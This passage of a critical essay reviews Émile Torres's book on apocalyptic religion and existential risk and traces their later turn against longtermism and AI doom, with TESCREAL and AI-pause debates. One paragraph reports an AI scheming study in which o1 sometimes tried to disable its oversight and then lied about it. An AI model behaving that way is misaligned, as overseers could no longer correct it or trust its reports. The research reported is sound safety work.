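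Torres replied to this in a footnote, arguing that the statistically abnormal cases are exactly the ones to worry about, because a single person or group may be enough to cause a catastrophe even if the average believer is harmless. That is a fair point, but it doesn't justify singling out religion. That would require showing that apocalyptic belief is more likely than, say, a grudge to produce such a person, and a handful of striking cases can't show that.

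Billet's team found that the kind of apocalyptic belief people hold affects how they respond to threats. Billet told DW that people who think they have a personal role in the apocalypse, and expect a utopia after it, can tolerate threats that distress others. This supports Torres's milder claim, that believers may neglect real dangers, but doesn't show that they would create them.

Researchers disagree about how far such beliefs drove the Islamic State. For *Talking to Foreign Fighters*, Dawson and Amarasingam (2017) interviewed 20 fighters, mostly from the West. They found little sign that poor prospects had led these fighters to join the war in Syria and Iraq, and thought that earlier studies had paid too little attention to religion. In a passage quoted in The Algemeiner's *New Study Emphasizes Islamism as Terrorist Foreign Fighters’ Main Motivation* (2017), they called it implausible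 that sincere religious commitment was not a primary motive. They recognised that terrorists' accounts of their own motives are hard to trust. Sincere religious commitment is also broader than an expectation that the world will end.

Dawson (2017) argued in *The Failure of Prophecy and the Future of IS* that apocalyptic belief partly explained Islamic State's mass executions and sexual slavery, because people who believe they are living in the last days stop caring about ordinary norms.

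The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer was more cautious, although Torres had relied on his work for the idea that radical change breeds radical religion. In *How ISIS Will End*, Juergensmeyer (2016) described ISIS as a coalition of Sunnis seeking power, global jihadists and an apocalyptic cult. Villagers who had fled told him their neighbours supported it for political and economic gain. He thought the apocalypse was a dominant motive for the inner circle, mattered to only some of the fighters and meant little to most local Sunnis. Even the leaders might have been brutal because their beliefs required it, or they might have needed brutality for other reasons and searched old traditions for a justification.

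*Jihad after the Fall of IS* (2023), which draws on interviews with eleven people in or close to jihadist circles in Sweden, leans towards the second explanation. Jihadist groups seem to choose apocalyptic themes that suit their strategy and to rework them after a defeat. The study also describes how end-times hopes grew among Muslims after disasters such as the Mongol conquest of Baghdad and the Arab defeat of 1967. If war and humiliation produce both the belief and the violence, the two will often appear together even when neither causes the other. Pregill (2016), in *The Islamic State in Historical and Comparative Perspective*, points out that Christian rulers around the year 1000 also presented their conquests as hastening the Second Coming, so the pattern is not unique to Islam.

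The Islamic State lost Dabiq to Turkish-backed rebels in October 2016, without the promised battle. Its followers said this could not be the real showdown, since neither the Mahdi nor the required coalition of eighty nations had come. Dawson quotes the historian Will McCants, who thought the leaders either had cynically exploited the prophecy or were sincerely reinterpreting it, as other apocalyptic groups do. Most such groups survive a failed prophecy, so we can't tell from this episode which explanation is right.

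The group's early years provide better evidence. Abu Ayyub al-Masri, who led its predecessor until 2010, was so sure the Mahdi was about to appear that he made strategic decisions that damaged his own organisation. A leader who used prophecy only as propaganda would have had no reason to do that, so apocalyptic belief was probably a cause of some leaders' actions. But al-Masri's decisions were bad strategy in a regional war, and they give little support to the idea that such people would try to kill everyone.

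### The missing aliens

Torres also suggested that the mixture of technology and religion might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations. In Mountain Beltway's account of the book, civilisations may destroy themselves when powerful new technologies collide with ancient, outmoded ideas. This would be a "great filter", the economist Robin Hanson's term for an obstacle that stops almost all life from spreading through space.

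But a filter has to stop nearly every civilisation, because we might notice even one that survived and spread. For end-times religion to be the filter, nearly every intelligent species would need something like it, and would have to keep believing it until the species could build doomsday weapons. We have no evidence about what aliens believe. Technology might be enough without religion. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) describes the astronomer Michael Garrett's proposal that advanced AI is the filter. Or life may be rare, a possibility raised in Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008), in which case we can't infer anything from the silence about how civilisations end.

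### Reception

The warmest praise came from people who had agreed to help promote the book. The IEET announcement carried three endorsements. Michael Shermer called the book "the most chilling reality check on over-optimism I've ever read", and David Pearce, a co-founder of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+, also endorsed it. The third endorsement came from James Hughes, executive director of the IEET, where Torres was an affiliate scholar. Hughes praised Torres for taking seriously the religious terms in which most people see the future.

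Independent reviews were few and mostly favorable. Anna Call of Foreword Reviews, a trade magazine that received free copies from the publisher, found the book thoroughly researched and compared its style to that of a report for policymakers. She thought the research would support its factual claims, "if not its opinions on religious activity", and expected the book to offend some Muslims. *Apocalypse How?* (Howe, 2016), a friendly interview in Torres's local paper, called the book "academically rigorous but accessible" in its short introduction.

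The geology teacher who writes Mountain Beltway reviewed the book in 2019. He had got to know Torres and invited them to speak to his class. He found the two accounts of prophecy the least engaging part, and "bonkers reading" for anyone outside the faiths, but thought they became useful when Torres turned to how believers act. On Goodreads, the book averages just under four stars out of five from 53 ratings. In the harshest review there, from 2022, a reader who disliked New Atheism accused Torres of fearmongering, of cheerfully defending eugenics and of wanting schools to teach children the right beliefs. The same reader thought Torres could not take other worldviews seriously.

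No academic journal appears to have reviewed *The End*. Torres cited it in the agential risk paper, but how widely other scholars cited it is unconfirmed. The journal *Futures* reviewed a different Torres book, the 2017 textbook *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, which is for students and new scholars. The reviewer, Steven Umbrello, who was also at the IEET, strongly recommended it.

The interviewer for Religion Dispatches asked the most searching questions. Asked whether the fear the book stirs up is healthy, Torres agreed that there was a lot of fear-mongering but said that policy needed "a kind of intelligent anxiety". When the interviewer then asked how to write about the end of the world without fear-mongering, Torres did not really say how, but answered that everything we value depends on avoiding a grand catastrophe and that the field probably lacked money because the subject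 is so uncomfortable. Torres had struggled with the last chapter and tried not to make its recommendations too specific. One idea they mentioned was an agency to monitor biological weapons, like the one that monitors nuclear material.

The interviewer also pointed out that 16 of the 17 people who had endorsed the book were men, and said that such a homogeneous group made him sceptical of transhumanist ideas. Torres accepted the criticism, blamed a patriarchal society and said that greater gender diversity was crucial. Torres called New Atheism "extremely masculine", perhaps even sexist, and thought existential risk studies was more egalitarian. The answer was candid, but it did not address the interviewer's underlying doubt about whether people with such similar backgrounds share the same blind spots.

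## Where Torres's later views part from the book

Torres left the outlook of *The End* in stages. In their newsletter article *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), they say they were an active member of the "TESCREAL movement" from 2009 to 2019, a period that includes the book's publication. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym in 2023 for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority.

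In October 2018 Torres still wrote as an insider. *Facing disaster* (2018), a paper in the journal Foresight, named three "Great Challenges": environmental degradation, the spread of dual-use technology, and misaligned superintelligence. These are the book's man-made dangers, with AI now in a separate category.

By 2021 Torres was attacking longtermism, in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, July) and *Against longtermism* (Aeon, October). In the Aeon essay, Torres called it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today" and mentioned having published a whole book defending the general idea four years earlier.

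Torres still feared AI, however. In August 2022 they wrote in the Washington Post that the arguments that a superintelligence might destroy us were "strong". They didn't report that they had "recently changed [their] tune" until June 2023, in the Truthdig article *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* So doubts about the danger from AI can't have been what first turned them against longtermism. Their history *Human Extinction* came out in July 2023, followed by the main TESCREAL paper, written with Gebru, in April 2024 and a paper on the ethics of extinction by AI in July 2025.

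### Is extinction by AI likely?

The 2025 paper, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, tells nearly the same story Torres told in 2016, about a machine that thinks far faster than we do and has concepts we cannot form. In this version, the machine invents a new physics, everyone on Earth dies within a week for reasons nobody understands, and the machine harvests the atoms in our bodies. But Torres now adds that they do not endorse the scenario and are "quite skeptical" of the "AI doomer" stance. They use the scenario only to ask how bad such an extinction would be.

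Three years earlier, Torres had told a similar story in earnest in *How AI could accidentally extinguish humankind* (2022). An AI ordered to establish world peace might launch every nuclear weapon, since there can be no war without people. Torres wrote that programmers could forbid this, then asked, "But what about its Plan B?" Torres also acknowledged that the whole worry might prove unfounded. The headline of Tangermann's report on the article, *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, was stronger than anything Torres had written.

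Ten months later, Torres mainly objected in Truthdig that nobody had explained how an AI could kill everyone. Bostrom had imagined hidden nanofactories that suddenly release nerve gas or mosquito-like robots worldwide. Yudkowsky had suggested a cold virus that makes people suggestible, and tiny machines that hide in the bloodstream and kill everybody at once. Torres thought such extraordinary claims needed extraordinary evidence, and found none.

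Doomers can reply that a superintelligence would use methods that look like magic to us, as Torres had argued in 2016. Torres now thought this reply made the discussion empty, because if the machine is that far beyond human understanding, human arguments that it would want to kill us may be wrong too. Doomers can also reply that the stakes are so high that even a tiny probability matters. Torres answered that this reasoning would justify absurd precautions, such as never sneezing because someone warns you that your next sneeze will blow up the universe.

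The sneeze argument works against anyone who relies on tiny probabilities, but the best-known doomers don't. Yudkowsky, for example, puts the chance of annihilation above 95 percent. The argument about magic is partly right. You can predict that a much stronger chess player will beat you without predicting their moves, but only because you know that the player wants to win. So a lot depends on what AI systems will pursue.

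The demand for a mechanism is hard to reconcile with the rest of Torres's work. *The End* warned that a lone individual might engineer a pandemic, and an AI with a skilled biologist's abilities and some way of getting laboratory work done could do the same by ordinary means. The 2025 paper describes an attack with drones or synthetic pathogens, combined with sabotage of infrastructure, as "slightly more plausible" than some other routes. Torres has a stronger case for doubting that such an attack would kill everyone, rather than a very large number of people.

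In a footnote, Torres dismisses *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of a rapid path to superintelligence, as "mostly sci-fi speculation". Torres was friends with its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when he was a graduate student. Torres cites the conjunction fallacy, in which added details make a story more believable even though they make it less probable. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance of happening. This is a good reason to doubt any particular scenario, but a much weaker reason to doubt its ending, which other scenarios may share.

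AI has progressed fast enough that "sci-fi" seems too dismissive a label for forecasts of rapid change, though this does not make any particular timetable right. In 2022 Torres cited a survey that gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2050. In July 2025, the month the paper came out, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and models have kept improving since.

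There is now also evidence of AI systems acting in ways nobody intended. OpenAI has published cases of misconduct by its own agents. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research reported in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) that OpenAI's o1 model sometimes tried to switch off its oversight when that oversight conflicted with its assigned goal, and usually kept up the deception when questioned. The researchers designed the tests to bring out such behaviour, so the results are better evidence of what a model can do than of how often it would do it in ordinary use.

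In November 2026 Axios reported on the fears of people who work at AI companies. These workers know more about the newest models than outsiders do, so their fears deserve some weight, though a fear is not the same as a forecast of extinction. Torres distrusts the alarm, and in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026) describes the publicity around Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as apparently a "coordinated effort" by TESCREAL people. Even if the publicity was coordinated, what it publicised could still be true.

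The evidence on how difficult AI is to control supports what Torres wrote in 2016 and 2022 more than their later scepticism. But how a loss of control would lead to everyone's death is still as uncertain as Torres said in 2023.

### Why extinction would be bad

In 2018 Torres accepted Bostrom's rule that reducing existential risk should take priority, and the Foresight paper measured its three challenges by the "expected value" that humanity could lose. Some longtermists have since dropped the strict rule. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi argue that there are many other ways to influence the long-term future, so an exclusive focus on existential risk can lead to harmful decisions. They still think the long-term future matters enormously, and Torres's disagreement is more basic than theirs.

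The 2025 paper separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or early death. On an equivalence view, extinction could be bad only for that reason. On a "further-loss" view, the absence of humanity afterwards is also bad.

On both views, a catastrophe that kills more and more people gets worse with each death until nobody is left. At that point the badness levels off on an equivalence view but jumps on a further-loss view. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the jump was so large that losing the last 1 percent of humanity would be much worse than losing the first 99 percent. For an equivalence theorist, the deaths of that last 1 percent, or 80 million people out of eight billion, count exactly as much as any other 80 million deaths.

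The two views disagree completely about an extinction in which nobody suffers or dies early. Suppose a superintelligence convinces everyone, by honest argument, that it is wrong to have children. People freely stop having them, live out their lives, and after about 120 years no humans are left. An equivalence theorist sees nothing bad in this. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

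The case for the equivalence view is that this extinction has no victims, because people who are never conceived don't miss anything. The view also avoids some strange trade-offs. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have argued that if 10^14 people are still to come, then cutting the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives, since 10^14 × 10^-8 is 10^6. In Current Affairs, Torres imagined the two philosophers choosing between a button that cuts the risk by this amount and a button that saves a million living people. Torres wrote that they would have to flip a coin. Most readers will probably share the intuition that they shouldn't.

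But someone can think extinction is a further loss without adding up future people. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something partly means wanting it to last. If everyone stopped having children, there would eventually be no more music, friendship or jokes, and a person might reasonably regret that even if nobody suffered. The button example doesn't rebut this objection.

The example also involves more suffering than it seems to. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks being born is always a harm, accepts that the last generation might be so miserable that having a few more children to ease the decline could be justified. This doesn't refute the equivalence view, but it means a harmless extinction is very unlikely.

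Torres writes that equivalence views "seem to be the most correct" but that they have some sympathy with further-loss views and with arguments that it would be better if humanity no longer existed. They also think suffering counts for more than happiness. According to the publisher's description of *Human Extinction*, Torres argues that extinction would be very bad in most circumstances, although the outcome might be good on balance. A strict equivalence theorist couldn't say the outcome might be good, because on that view a world without people is neither good nor bad.

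Torres still thinks future people matter. In an essay for the New Statesman, they write that climate change will last for about 10,000 years, or 400 generations, and that the suffering of those generations counts as much as ours. But Torres distinguishes harming people who will exist from failing to create people who otherwise wouldn't. In Current Affairs, Torres complained that longtermists neglect such harm because they worry about people who might never be created. On this longtermist reasoning, warming that kills millions but leaves humanity able to recover looks small beside the loss of 10^58 possible digital people.

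Avital Balwit, who defended longtermism against these essays, objected that Torres quoted selectively. Torres had quoted Bostrom's remark that reducing existential risk should be priorities one through four, but left out that he was describing what follows for standard utilitarians. Torres replied that Balwit had got almost everything wrong. Balwit's objection to the quotation was fair, though the conclusion does follow for anyone who accepts the utilitarian premise.

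The disagreement matters less to the debate about AI than one might expect. A 1 percent chance that AI kills eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. An equivalence theorist who took even the lower estimates seriously would have a strong reason to worry about AI, so Torres's lack of worry must rest on their doubts about the probability.

Torres has also reversed their view of posthumans. In 2016 they hoped wiser successors would replace us. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) accuses the TESCREAL movement of close ties to "pro-extinctionism" because most of its members want posthumans to take over from our species, even if those posthumans are transformed versions of ourselves. By that standard, Torres was a pro-extinctionist in 2016 too. If people chose the change freely and nobody died early, an equivalence view would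 give no reason to object. Torres's best objection is that the change would not happen that way. Torres argued in Truthdig that pursuing this utopia already harms people, such as the Kenyan workers paid as little as $1.32 an hour to sift through violent and abusive text for OpenAI, and that most of humanity would lose if the pursuit succeeded.

### Science or faith

Torres had already noticed religious echoes in transhumanism in 2016. They told Religion Dispatches that Kurzweil offers believers everlasting life and warns a doubter that he will be "left behind". But Torres thought existential risk studies was different because it rested on evidence.

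In their TESCREAL thesis, Gebru and Torres extend the charge to the field itself. They argue that the seven ideologies overlap, share founders and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. Extropianism was an early form of transhumanism, singularitarians expect a runaway technological leap, cosmists want to spread intelligence through the universe, and the rationalists are the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. On this account, people who race to build superintelligence and people who warn that it will kill us belong to the same faith, in which AI brings either paradise or apocalypse.

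Torres's case against longtermism draws partly on their own history. "Longtermism was my religion after I gave up Christianity," they wrote in the New Statesman, except that humans had to build paradise themselves. They had studied utopian movements that became violent and found that these shared a vision of a future of almost infinite value and a belief that the ends can justify the means. They saw both in longtermism. They cited Yudkowsky's proposal that countries should be willing to strike data centres even at the risk of nuclear war, and Bostrom's proposal that policymakers should consider global surveillance.

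This is similar to the book's argument about religious believers, with longtermists in their place, and it has a similar weakness. Most of the evidence is what longtermists have written, and we can't judge from a few alarming passages how likely anyone is to act on them. The clearest example of conduct is Sam Bankman-Fried, the longtermist cryptocurrency billionaire whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023, but it is hard to separate the influence of his philosophy from that of ordinary greed. Torres also reports that three colleagues withdrew from joint projects under pressure after Torres criticised longtermism. If so, that is bad behaviour, but it can happen in secular academic fields too.

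Several critics think the acronym groups people who don't belong together. Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine Asterisk that Torres treats different philosophies as one and takes thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he was being grouped with cosmists although he had never met one. James Hughes, who had endorsed *The End*, wrote with Eli Sennesh on the IEET's blog that TESCREAL is a left-wing conspiracy theory that ignores how some of these philosophies contradict each other. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the idea "highly polemical", and Torres replied that this is "in the eye of the beholder".

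Torres has answered the charge of lumping, in a reply quoted in the article on successionism, by saying that "TESCREAL" simply names the dominant Silicon Valley worldview and that a TESCREAList is someone who accepts it. That definition fits people like Bostrom, who helped to shape both transhumanism and longtermism, but it fits poorly for someone who fears AI and has no interest in posthumans or space. The history of an idea also doesn't show whether it is true. Torres was right in 2016 to say that what matters is whether there are good reasons for a belief. Researchers can now observe whether AI agents evade monitoring, so part of the debate can draw on a kind of evidence that no one has for the Rapture.

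Torres also turned against New Atheism, some of whose members had supported the book. In *Godless grifters*, a 2021 essay for Salon, they argued that leading New Atheists had merged with the far right. Their targets included Michael Shermer, who had endorsed the book, and Peter Boghossian, Torres's co-author at Vice. Torres objected to their politics and conduct and did not return to religion. But the essay makes the book's contrast between reason and faith look too simple, since in Torres's view people who prided themselves on their rationality had gone badly astray.

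### Whether technology can be stopped

In 2016 Torres compared humanity to passengers on a ship with the wind blowing in one direction, and thought we should accept what seemed inevitable. By 2022 Torres wanted AI research to slow down or even pause, and wanted governments to impose this if researchers refused. Torres says the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk, had ousted them after they turned against techno-optimism and raised ideas such as a moratorium on AI. In March 2023 the same institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause.

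Torres had thought uranium easier to control than microbes because it is scarce. The best argument for the later view applies the same reasoning to the most powerful AI, which depends on scarce chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Governments could plausibly keep track of a few enormous buildings full of these chips.

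Existing abilities would be much harder to contain, because companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have published models that anyone can download, and no government can recall the copies. A moratorium might therefore stop the largest new systems but not the spread of what older ones can do. It would also need enforcement. Torres did not explain in 2022 what should happen if a country refused to comply, and they have since condemned Yudkowsky's answer, military force.

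Governments have been willing to intervene, but so far mostly with measures much milder than a halt. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their systems for safety before release, and in 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and regulates others. These steps make regulation look more feasible than Torres expected in 2016.

### What did not change

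Torres still thinks the greatest danger of extinction comes from technology rather than nature. They were already pessimistic in 2016, when they told Religion Dispatches that they would not have a child, and that there were legitimate questions about creating someone who will suffer and eventually die, even in the best world we can imagine.

Torres also still wants to prevent catastrophes. In the 2025 paper they argue that an equivalence theorist has very strong reasons to do so, because the deaths of eight billion people would be worse than anyone can imagine. They add that people who knew everything was ending would suffer in a way survivors of ordinary disasters do not, since nobody could console them by saying that it isn't the end of the world.

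In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), written just after the American midterm elections, Torres called the AI race "out-of-control". They also said they were founding an anti-TESCREAL institute, which they hoped would influence young progressives entering Congress.
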